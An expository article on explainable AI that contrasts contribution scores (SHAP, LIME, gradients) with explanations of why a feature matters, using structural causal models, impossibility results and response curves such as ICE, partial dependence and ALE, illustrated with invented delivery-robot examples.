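# Explaining why a feature contributes to an output, not only how much, in machine learning and robotics

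## Contribution scores and the question "why"

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. Its best-known tools produce contribution scores, which show what share of an output each input accounts for. For example, when a delivery robot slows down near a pedestrian, the score might be "distance to person: 70%". A user learns from this that distance counted for more than anything else the robot measured, but not why distance matters.

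A model here is a function that turns inputs into an output, and developers usually fit it to data. An input feature is one measurable input, such as an applicant's income, a word in an email or a distance reading from a laser scanner. The output may be a category, a probability or, in the robot's case, a speed. A contribution score is the number that an attribution method gives an input feature for its share in one output. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) names SHAP and LIME as the two most widely adopted methods of explaining a model after training without changing it.

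Scores are easy to find for a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, where the share of feature $i$ is $\beta_i x_i$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that this product implicitly compares the feature's actual value with zero, which may be an odd baseline. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no single coefficient per feature, so they need a more general method.

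### How the scores come about

SHAP takes its recipe from game theory. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. To find out what one employee is worth, compare the profit with and without her for every possible group of colleagues, then take a weighted average of the differences. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put features in the place of employees:

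$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset of $F$ that excludes feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is therefore the change in expected output from adding feature $i$, averaged over all orderings.

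Suppose the robot has two readings, distance to the nearest person and wetness of the floor (the figures are invented). With neither reading known, the expected speed is 1.5 metres per second. Knowing only the distance lowers it to 0.9, knowing only that the floor is wet lowers it to 1.3, and knowing both lowers it to 0.5. Distance therefore lowers the expected speed by 0.6 if it is added first and by 0.8 if it is added second, an average of 0.7. The wet floor lowers it by 0.2 or 0.4, an average of 0.3. The two scores add up to the whole drop of 1.0, and distance accounts for 70% of it.

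Most models cannot run with a reading missing, so the software has to fill the gap. Usually it draws replacement values from a background distribution, a collection of inputs that stand in for the unknown features, and averages the model's outputs. Chen and colleagues note that the common method, which ignores how the missing features relate to the known ones, amounts to changing the model's inputs without changing the world they describe.

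Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among methods whose scores add up in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions together. The scores must sum to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. This strong result about fair division determines how to split the lost metre per second, but it contains no information about pedestrians or brakes.

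*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this local fit are the scores.

Gradient scores measure how steeply the output changes with each input feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied them to images as a "saliency map". The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a large gradient at a pixel marks where a small change would most change the prediction.

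Contribution scores can be useful without explaining why a feature contributes to an output. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the test messages. The words with high scores included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, so the scores showed that the model should not be trusted. But they found out why "Posting" had a high score by examining the training data separately. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

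### Three senses of "why"

The robot's user could accept any of these answers:

- The rule that links feature and output. Below two metres, the closer the person, the lower the speed; beyond two metres, distance makes no difference.
- The internal steps that carry the effect. The scanner reading falls below a threshold, the planning software raises the cost of fast routes, and the motor controller receives a lower target speed.
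- The goal or the fact in the world that makes the feature matter. People change direction without warning, a robot needs room to brake, and the company wants nobody hurt.

All of these are process explanations, which describe how an input feature brings about the output, and a person can have one without the others. Two robots might follow the same speed curve, one because a programmer typed it in and the other because a neural network learned it from recordings. They would follow the same rule through different internal steps. A third robot might follow the curve so that people can comfortably take a parcel from it. The score of 70% could apply to all three robots.

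Philosophers drew similar distinctions long before machine learning. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that draws on more than 250 social science publications, borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are spherical because of physics, whereas ball bearings are spherical because somebody designed them that way for a reason. Aristotle's scheme is finer and gives four explanations of why a pen contains ink: its material keeps the ink from leaking, containing ink is part of being a pen, somebody filled it, and pens are for writing. Filling the pen corresponds fairly well to internal steps and writing to a goal, but "being a pen" corresponds more loosely to a rule.

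In a classifier trained on data, a single feature often has no designer's purpose behind it. No designer decided that "Posting" should count, for example, so the reason it contributes is a fact about the world, namely how newsgroup messages looked. Goals and facts about the world belong in the same category because both lie outside the model, and examining its arithmetic won't reveal them.

### What makes an answer an explanation

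The most useful standard for the rule comes from the philosopher James Woodward. In his 2003 account, an explanation needs a generalisation that relates changes in one variable to changes in another, and the first variable's actual value. The generalisation must be at least roughly true and, given that value, must yield the actual outcome. It must also correctly predict a different outcome for at least one other value that an intervention could give the first variable.

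When a baseball breaks a window, the statement "Glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed, and this ball was faster than that" clearly explains why. "Had the Earth been much heavier, the window would have survived" may well be true, since the ball would have dropped short, but it explains almost nothing to a listener who cannot see the generalisation behind it.

The condition carries over to a trained model $b$ with little change. An explanation of the output $b(x_1)$ is a generalisation $G$ that agrees with the model at $x_1$, within a chosen margin $\delta$, and also at some other input $x_2$ where the model's output is different. This explains only the model's output, and the direction of explanation can be the reverse of the direction of causation in the world. For example, if a program computes a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the shadow's length explains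 the program's output, even though the pole causes the shadow.

This requirement alone is easy to meet. A table that lists every possible input beside its output would meet it without being useful. Woodward and others therefore also consider how deep an explanation is, and prefer generalisations that are accurate, cover many cases and use variables at a sensible level of abstraction. When a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also correctly predicts that the pigeon would peck at a crimson card.

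Saliency maps do badly by Woodward's condition, because they show which pixels matter but not how they matter. A Shapley value does little better, because it averages many different comparisons. LIME can meet the condition where its local approximation is accurate, since a person can then use it to answer what-if questions. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares such approximations to scientific models like Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers but breaks down at very large and very small scales. The limits within which a LIME approximation is accurate are usually not given, and Mittelstadt and colleagues complained that the field generally avoided testing the limits of its approximations.

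A good explanation also depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind. Miller argues that people almost always want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't state the alternative. The literature calls the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In Miller's running example, a program that labels pictures of arthropods might label one picture "bee". The number of legs is a good answer to "why a bee rather than a spider?", since bees have six and spiders have eight. It doesn't answer "why a bee rather than a fly?", because flies also have six, so the explanation has to mention the sting or the four wings.

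A SHAP score has a built-in foil, the average prediction over the background distribution. The robot's user may have had a different foil in mind. "Why did it slow down rather than stop?" and "why did it slow down rather than steer around her?" need different answers, and the 70% was computed for neither. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some why-questions have no foil. These questions, typically asked out of curiosity, are about the plain fact and need an unbroken causal chain as an answer. Even for these questions, Miller holds that extracting and displaying a causal chain is only causal attribution, and that a lay user may not understand it.

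The standard for the internal steps comes from a group of philosophers of science known as the new mechanists. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) requires an explanation to describe what lies between a cause and its effect, which Woodward's condition does not. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In its example of a nerve signal, one neuron releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the next neuron and so change its voltage. If a mechanism is written as A→B→C, each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow that nobody can fill in leaves the explanation incomplete. "The person was one metre away, so the robot slowed down" is a single arrow with no activity filled in.

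Machamer and colleagues limited their claims to molecular biology and neurobiology, left other fields as an open question, and gave no checklist for what counts as a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanists have generally avoided necessary and sufficient conditions and instead describe qualitatively how scientists use the word. So it is debatable whether a pattern of activity in a neural network is an "entity" in Machamer and colleagues' sense. This matters for research on circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers claim carry out a particular computation.

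### Structural causal models

Both the rule and the steps become easier to handle once somebody writes them as equations. A structural causal model has two groups of variables. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, with a probability distribution over those values. Each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value from its causes. A toy version of the robot, simpler than the one above, needs two equations:

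$$A = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D < 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad V = 1.5 - 0.8A - U$$

$D$ is the distance to the person in metres, $A$ is a proximity alarm, $V$ is the robot's speed, and $U$ covers everything else that slows the robot, such as a wet floor. $D$ and $U$ come from outside the model.

An observer who sees that the alarm is off can conclude that the person is at least two metres away. If a technician instead switches the alarm off by hand, an intervention written as $do(A=0)$, the first equation no longer applies and the person may be right beside the robot. Changing $D$ while the alarm is held off does not change $V$, so in this model distance affects speed only through the alarm.

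A counterfactual asks what would have happened on one particular occasion. Say the person was one metre away and the robot moved at 0.5 metres per second. The calculation has three stages:

1. Abduction: work out the unseen conditions from what happened. The alarm was on, so $U = 1.5 - 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.2$.
2. Action: change the variable in question, here by setting $D = 5$.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same $U$. The alarm stays off, and $V = 1.5 - 0.2 = 1.3$.

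If the person had been five metres away, the robot would have moved at 1.3 metres per second. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used models of this type to define an "actual cause". As Miller summarises it, the cause and effect must both have occurred, there must be some other value of the cause under which the effect would not occur, and the cause must contain nothing irrelevant. The person's distance of one metre meets all three conditions, so it is an actual cause of the robot's low speed.

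### What, how and why (not)

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, uses structural causal models to organize the whole field of explanation methods by whether the question is about the data, the model or a single decision. In Karimi's view, each kind of question requires its own kind of causal reasoning.

| Question | Subject | What somebody might ask | Reasoning needed | Methods that Karimi places here |
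|---|---|---|---|---|
| What? | The data | What factors generate the data? | Observation | Clustering, generative models |
| How? | The model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | Intervention | SHAP, LIME, saliency maps |
| Why (not)? | One decision | Would the decision differ if the input had been different? | Counterfactual | Counterfactual examples, explanations by concept |

A question's wording does not determine its category. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a what-question because it concerns the world that produced the data, while "How can I change my loan rejection?" is a why (not) question. Miller had earlier proposed a what, how and why scheme with the same three types of reasoning, but counted what-if questions as how-questions, so the border between the last two rows is evidently a matter of convention.

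Karimi also argues that a true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary for complete answers to all of these questions. Sufficiency is plausible, since someone who knew every equation could calculate any answer. The necessity result is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the questions, so a wrong model must get at least one answer wrong. Karimi presents the results as an ideal to approximate and concedes that the true model is rarely available. Causal discovery from data needs very large samples and often produces several causal graphs that fit the observations equally well. Karimi adds that scores and saliency maps may be good enough when the aim is only to spot patterns, biases or anomalies.

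SHAP and LIME are in the "how" row, but they cover only one part of how a model works. They measure how much the output responds to inputs and leave out the internal steps. To trace those steps, a researcher can treat the network itself as a structural causal model, with its layers and outputs as the endogenous variables and the particular input as given from outside. The researcher can then set a value inside the network, much as the technician switched off the alarm.

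A table of contribution scores has no row for goals. The robot's makers had a reason for wanting it to move slowly near people, but that reason may not appear in the data, the layers of a network or the record of one decision. Someone could add "harm to people" as a variable in a causal model of the robot and its surroundings, but they would first have to know that the makers cared about it.

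## What a contribution score leaves undetermined

Two delivery robots can have identical contribution scores in the same situation and still follow different rules. Suppose each robot has two yes-or-no inputs, where $x_1$ is 1 if the floor is wet and $x_2$ is 1 if a person is near. The output is how hard the robot brakes, where 1 means full braking, 0 means none and a negative number means the robot speeds up. All four combinations of inputs are equally likely. Both robots are currently on a wet floor with a person near.

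Robot A brakes only if both conditions hold ($x_1$ AND $x_2$). Robot B adds the conditions up, $-\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{4}x_1 + \tfrac{3}{4}x_2$.

| Floor | Person | Robot A brakes | Robot B brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Near | 1 | 1 |
| Dry | Near | 0 | 1/4 |
| Wet | Not near | 0 | 1/4 |
| Dry | Not near | 0 | −1/2 |

Both robots brake fully now, and both have an average output of 1/4. In robot A, knowing only that the floor is wet raises the expected braking from 1/4 to 1/2, and also knowing about the person raises it to 1. The wet floor therefore adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, an average of 3/8. In robot B, the expected braking goes from 1/4 to 5/8 to 1, so the wet floor adds 3/8 in either position. The two inputs are symmetrical, so the person's score is also 3/8 in both robots.

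If the floor dries while the person stays near, robot A stops braking and robot B's braking drops to 1/4. Someone with only the scores could not have predicted this difference, so the scores fail Woodward's condition for an explanation. They also don't give the size of the change, which is 1 in robot A and 3/4 in robot B.

Averaging loses the information that, in robot A, the effect of a wet floor depends on whether a person is near. Some methods report such interactions separately. The Shapley formula takes one expected output for every subset of the features and returns one score per feature. With 20 features, it reduces more than a million expected outputs to 20 scores, so a great many models must share the same scores.

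Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a single prediction gives only one equation, with an unknown score for each feature, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Designers of attribution methods therefore add axioms to narrow the choice. These axioms can settle which scores a model gets, but the scores still aren't enough to reconstruct the model.

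### The same rule with different internal steps

Someone who knew robot A's whole table would still not know how the robot computes it. One program might multiply the inputs, $x_1 x_2$. Another might add them and apply a threshold, $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, as a single unit in many neural networks does. The two formulas agree on all four rows of the table, so no test on binary inputs can tell the programs apart. They differ at (0.5, 0.5), where the product is 0.25 and the threshold formula gives 0, but that input never occurs because the floor is recorded only as wet or dry. The gradients at (1,1) are also the same, 1 for each input.

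A tester who can input fractions can tell these two apart. But the same tester could never distinguish a program that multiplies its inputs from one that squares their sum and difference to compute $\tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2\right]$, because this expression equals $x_1x_2$ for every pair of numbers.

Many designers of attribution methods intend scores not to depend on a model's internal steps. Wang and colleagues list "implementation invariance" among the widely accepted axioms. Under this axiom, two models that always give the same outputs must get the same scores, whatever happens inside them. That is sensible for a question about inputs and outputs, but a method that satisfies the axiom cannot reveal the internal steps.

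Some image methods do depend on a network's internal steps. Guided backpropagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and removes negative signals, which is why, as Wang and colleagues note, it cannot show that a pixel counted against the output. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods like this with what they called sanity checks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output end, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly did and still showed the object's outline, so they could not have depended much on what the network had learned.

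The check became a common minimum requirement for new methods, but Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that maps with no useful information can also do well on it.

### How far the impossibility theorems reach

Robots A and B are a two-feature case of a more general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that some of the best-known methods can do no better than random guessing when a person uses them to infer how a model behaves. The result covers methods with two properties:

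- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output and a reference output.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat using scores as a form of hypothesis testing. A person asks a specific question about the model, such as how income affects the predicted probability of a loan default or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark, and uses the scores to choose between possible answers.

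A contribution score can fail to show how changing a feature would change the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model with one input computes $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, and $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the feature's score is +2. This output is already the maximum, and raising $x$ to 2 would lower it to 1, although the person may well infer from the score that a higher $x$ would raise it. The model $g(x) = 2x$ gives the same person the same output and score, but raising $x$ to 2 would increase the output to 4.

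The theorem makes an assumption about the models as well as the methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* requires the set of models under consideration to be "moderately rich", a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Without this assumption, the theorem's conclusion can fail. Kumar and colleagues derive that if a model is linear and its features are independent, the score of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$. A person who already knows that both conditions hold can divide the score by $x_i - E[X_i]$ to recover the coefficient exactly. The theorem also doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about every neural network, only that it can mislead them.

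*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the result is less surprising than it sounds, because nobody would expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. It presents what it calls a bleaker theorem, which shows that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. But it also proves a positive result for scores for groups of features, and builds a neural network based on it.

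### Irrelevant features with high scores

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use logic to challenge Shapley values. They look for minimal sets of features that, when held at their present values, guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set and irrelevant otherwise. Their models are Boolean functions, with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and they assume that all inputs are equally likely.

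One of their functions could describe a burglar alarm with a power switch and three doors. The alarm sounds if the power is on and exactly one door is open. When the power is on and all three doors are shut, the alarm is silent. The shut doors guarantee silence with or without power, so the power is irrelevant in the logical sense. Yet in this state the power has a Shapley value of 0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 of each shut door.

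Conversely, a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. Suppose the output copies $x_1$ when $x_3 = 0$ and $x_2$ when $x_3 = 1$. All three inputs are 1, and so is the output. Here $x_3$ is relevant because $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$ together guarantee the output, but neither does so alone. If only $x_1$ is known, learning that $x_3 = 1$ lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. If only $x_2$ is known, learning it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1. These two changes cancel, and learning $x_3$ changes nothing in the other orderings, so its Shapley value is zero.

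Huang and Marques-Silva proved that functions with these failures exist for any number of features. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) examined all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four inputs to see how common the failures are.

| Failure, for at least one input | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one (ignoring signs) | 61.72% |
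| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all (ignoring signs) | 1.90% |

The last failure, the one in the alarm example, is rarer than the table suggests, because the table counts a function even if the failure occurs on only one input. It occurred in 1,664 of 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about one in 630. Classifiers are also not Boolean functions picked at random, so none of these figures is a failure rate for models in use.

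Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed". I think that goes further than the counterexamples justify. Switching the power on does make the alarm more likely to sound when nobody knows the state of the doors, and 0.17 is a correct average of effects like that. It is a mistake to read the score as a measure of what guarantees the silence. But supporters of the method have encouraged that reading. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised a contribution of zero for any feature with "no influence on the prediction". The axiom behind that promise applies only to a feature that never changes the expected output in any combination, and the alarm's power switch changes it in several.

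The SHAP tool also introduces error when it estimates Shapley values. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the tool's scores with exact Shapley values for a family of classifiers where these can be calculated, and the two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

### Which game the score divides up

Shapley values also depend on how the software fills in the unknown features. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common choices. The conditional (or observational) version averages over inputs that are realistic given the known features. The interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two a catch-22.

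In the conditional version, the scores depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. Suppose robot A's records contain a second column that always matches "person near". Under Kumar and colleagues' formulas, the wet floor's score then rises from 3/8 to 5/12, while the score for "person near" falls from 3/8 to 1/6 and its copy also gets 1/6. The two copies together score 1/3, less than "person near" did alone, although the robot brakes exactly as before. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one column is a sensitive attribute and the other a harmless-looking copy of it, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers.

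The interventional version never gives a score to a feature the model ignores, but it has to run the model on inputs that could not occur. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the third feature is the product of the first two. The software might set the first two to 2 and 3 and the third to 10 instead of 6. The model never saw inputs like this in training, so its output has little to do with what it learned, yet that output still counts toward the score. Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones, so that the scores make the models look fair.

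Some problems remain whichever version the analyst picks. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features, each with a mean of zero, every feature gets the same score, the output divided by $d$, whatever its own value. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and both features score 1/2. But adding 1 to the first input raises the output to 1.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 11. Kumar and colleagues connect this with the additivity axiom, which requires the scores for the sum of two games to equal the sums of the separate scores. The axiom suits models that add up their features. The game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein described it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms that make Shapley values unique.

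A score can also describe the model accurately but mislead users about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other methods assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the model's target. Suppose a robot locates pedestrians using a distance reading that contains an error from vibration, and a second sensor measures the vibration alone. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The vibration reading is a suppressor by this definition, because it is unrelated to where the pedestrians are. The model does use it, so a non-zero score is accurate. But a user who sees "vibration: 30%" is likely to conclude that vibration has something to do with pedestrians, because the score does not show that the model uses the reading only to cancel an error.

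### The same age in a different encoding

Scores also depend on how a feature is recorded. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest (a collection of many decision trees) on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without retraining the model, Patel then rounded the ages it received into 3, 5 or 10 bins, which had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. With three bins of equal width, everybody younger than about 41 counted as 29.2 years old.

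Patel used SHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 predictions each time. Both methods use random sampling, so Patel first measured how much the scores changed when the same explanation was rerun. The typical change in age's SHAP score was 2.4 to 59 times that noise, depending on the bins. LIME's score for age changed by more than its own noise in only two of the six arrangements, partly because LIME was much noisier than SHAP.

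The predictions hardly changed. Between 0.8% and 5.8% of people moved to the other predicted class, but 45% to 94% had a change in age's SHAP score that was large compared with the noise, without any change of class. In the arrangement with the factor of 59, the typical change was about two percentage points of predicted probability.

Rounding the ages also changes the model's input. Patel shows that for SHAP the experiment is mathematically the same as explaining the original model on rounded ages, with rounded ages in the background distribution too, so the change in the score is not simply an error by SHAP. It is still a problem for a reader who takes the score as a fact about a person's age, because its size depends partly on a data-processing decision that few explanations mention.

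### What the scores are good for

Rounding changed the order of the features much less than the sizes of their scores. In every arrangement Patel tried, the three highest-scoring features were typically the same before and after rounding. Someone who wanted a shortlist of features to investigate would barely have noticed the change.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) says that scores can help with selecting features, debugging models and improving users' trust. The newsgroup classifier is a good example of debugging, since a high score for "Posting" led the researchers to examine the training data. Trust is a more doubtful benefit, because a model that discriminates can be built to have reassuring scores.

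Zhang and colleagues also defend the methods as a family. They draw on a proof that eight of them, including LIME, SHAP's main algorithm and plain gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler one around the input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure approximation error. Two methods can therefore give different scores for the same prediction without either being wrong, because they summarize different sets of inputs. A score is much easier to defend when it is reported with a description of those inputs. Kumar and colleagues criticize Shapley values but accept them in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

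Changing the game can also remove particular failures. In the burglar alarm example, we can give a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the present output and 0 if it doesn't. Only sets with all three doors guarantee silence, so each door gets a Shapley value of 1/3 and the power gets zero. The same change works for every Boolean function. Adding a relevant feature to at least one set creates a guarantee, so its score is always positive, whereas adding an irrelevant feature never does, so its score is always zero. But this method requires checking whether each set guarantees the output, which quickly becomes impractical for large models.

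Even this repair does not distinguish robot A from robot B. In both, full braking is guaranteed only when the floor is wet and a person is near, so each feature scores 1/2 in each robot. Querying the model on other inputs does distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that simple brute-force querying can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and these two robots can be told apart with one query that tests whether the robot still brakes when the floor is dry and the person has not moved.

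## The rule that links a feature to the output

A single query was enough to tell robot A from robot B because each has only two yes-or-no inputs. Continuous inputs require more queries. A researcher changes one feature in small steps, runs the model at each step and plots the outputs, without needing to see inside the model.

### Response curves

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which plots the output for one case as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. For example, a record in a robot's log might show a wet floor and a person three metres away. An analyst can change only the distance, to half a metre, then one metre, then one and a half, and note the speed each time. The curve gives the output at every distance for that case, so it meets Woodward's condition wherever it isn't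 flat.

The average of the curves for all $n$ records is the partial dependence curve, which *Tree-Based Bayesian Treatment Effect Analysis* (2018) traces to a 2001 paper by Friedman:

$$PD_i(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(z,\; x^{(k)}_{-i}\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is the value given to feature $i$, and $x^{(k)}_{-i}$ stands for all the other features of record $k$.

In robot A, wetting the floor raises the braking from 0 to 1 if a person is near and leaves it at 0 otherwise, so the average rises from 0 to 1/2. In robot B, wetting the floor adds 3/4 whether or not a person is near, so the average rises from −1/8 to 5/8. Even the average curves therefore differ, although the two robots had identical Shapley values. The individual curves also show why they differ. Robot A's are not parallel, while robot B's are, which means that the floor has the same effect in robot B whether or not a person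 is near. Goldstein and colleagues include a visual test for this additive structure.

An average can also hide an effect completely. A stairway light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up. Raising the lower switch turns the light on if the upper one is down, and off if the upper one is up. The ICE curves for these two cases cross. If the upper switch's two positions are equally common, the curves average to a partial dependence curve that is flat at 1/2, as though the lower switch did nothing.

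Curves also cross in real models. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) plots one curve per patient for four predictors in a clinical risk model. Some patients' predicted risk jumps between chest pain types 3 and 4, and for another predictor some curves are U-shaped while others only rise or only fall. The paper warns that such differences can come from noise or overfitting rather than from real differences between patients. That matters to a doctor, but the curves still correctly describe what an overfitted model does. *VINE* (2019) also points out that thousands of overlapping lines are hard to read.

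### Features that move together

Partial dependence has the same problem as the interventional Shapley value, because it combines each value of one feature with every record's values for the other features, and some of these combinations never occur.

Suppose a robot measures the distance to a person with both a laser and a camera, and the two always agree. The distances in its log are spread evenly between 1 and 5 metres. Its speed is 0.15 times the laser reading plus 0.15 times the camera reading, so it drives at between 0.3 and 1.5 metres per second. If the readings differ by more than half a metre, which never happened in training, the model happens to output 0. (The figures are invented.)

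To find the partial dependence at a laser reading of 1 metre, the software combines that reading with every camera reading in the log. The model outputs 0 for seven-eighths of these combinations, and the average output is about 0.04 metres per second. The curve rises to 0.34 at 4.5 metres and then drops to 0.18 at 5 metres. A reader would wrongly conclude that the robot crawls everywhere and slows down when people are furthest away.

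Accumulated local effects (ALE), which *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) proposed, avoid most of these combinations. *A machine learning approach to predict university enrolment choices* (2024) sets out the calculation:

1. Divide the feature's range into short intervals.
2. For each record in an interval, run the model with the feature at the interval's upper end and again at its lower end, and take the difference.
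3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

With intervals of 20 centimetres, the laser and camera never differ by more than 20 centimetres during the calculation. Each interval contributes 0.03, and the 20 intervals between 1 and 5 metres add up to 0.6. The camera's curve also rises by 0.6, and together they account for the whole rise of 1.2 metres per second. In the continuous version, which *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) gives, the slope of the model replaces the differences:

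$$ALE_i(x_i) = \int_{z_0}^{x_i} E\!\left[\frac{\partial f(z, X_{-i})}{\partial z} \,\middle|\, X_i = z\right] dz - C$$

The condition $X_i = z$ restricts the average to records in which the feature actually has that value, and the constant $C$ centres the curve. ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. For one feature, ALE runs the model twice per record, whereas partial dependence runs it once per record for every point on the curve.

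An ALE curve is correct for small changes to a feature and for changes that the other features follow, but it doesn't predict the result of a large intervention on one feature alone. In the robot's curve, speed rises by 0.6 metres per second as the laser reading goes from 1 to 5 metres. But if a technician raised the reading that much while the camera still showed 1 metre, the robot would stop. The curve adds up the effects of small changes made to different records, and no single record is changed across the whole range.

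*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) turns the method into an importance score. Zhu and Apley report that its rankings are similar to those from Shapley values when features are mildly correlated, and more reliable when they are strongly correlated. The score measures how much a feature matters, but a reader who wants the rule linking that feature to the output still needs the accumulated local effects curve.

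### Main effects and interactions

Parallel and crossing curves show whether features interact, and a decomposition puts a size on it. For two independent features, it writes the model as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$$

The constant $f_0$ is the average output. The main effect $f_1(x_1)$ is the partial dependence at $x_1$ minus that average, and $f_2(x_2)$ is defined the same way. The interaction $f_{12}$ is what remains of the output after subtracting these three terms.

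On a wet floor with a person near, the two robots split up like this:

| Part of the output | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Wet floor alone | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Person near alone | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Both together | 1/4 | 0 |
| Braking | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value gives each feature its main effect plus half of the interaction. This is 1/4 + 1/8 for robot A and 3/8 + 0 for robot B. Both sums equal 3/8, so the scores do not show the difference between the robots.

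In this example, the four numbers in the split determine the entire rule. Wet and dry floors are equally common and the effects average to zero, so changing the floor from wet to dry reverses the sign of both its main effect and the interaction. Drying the floor gives 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 for robot A and 1/4 − 3/8 + 3/8 − 0 = 1/4 for robot B. Both results match the robots' behaviour. When features take more than two values, four numbers are not enough, and a reader needs the curves $f_1$ and $f_2$ and the surface $f_{12}$.

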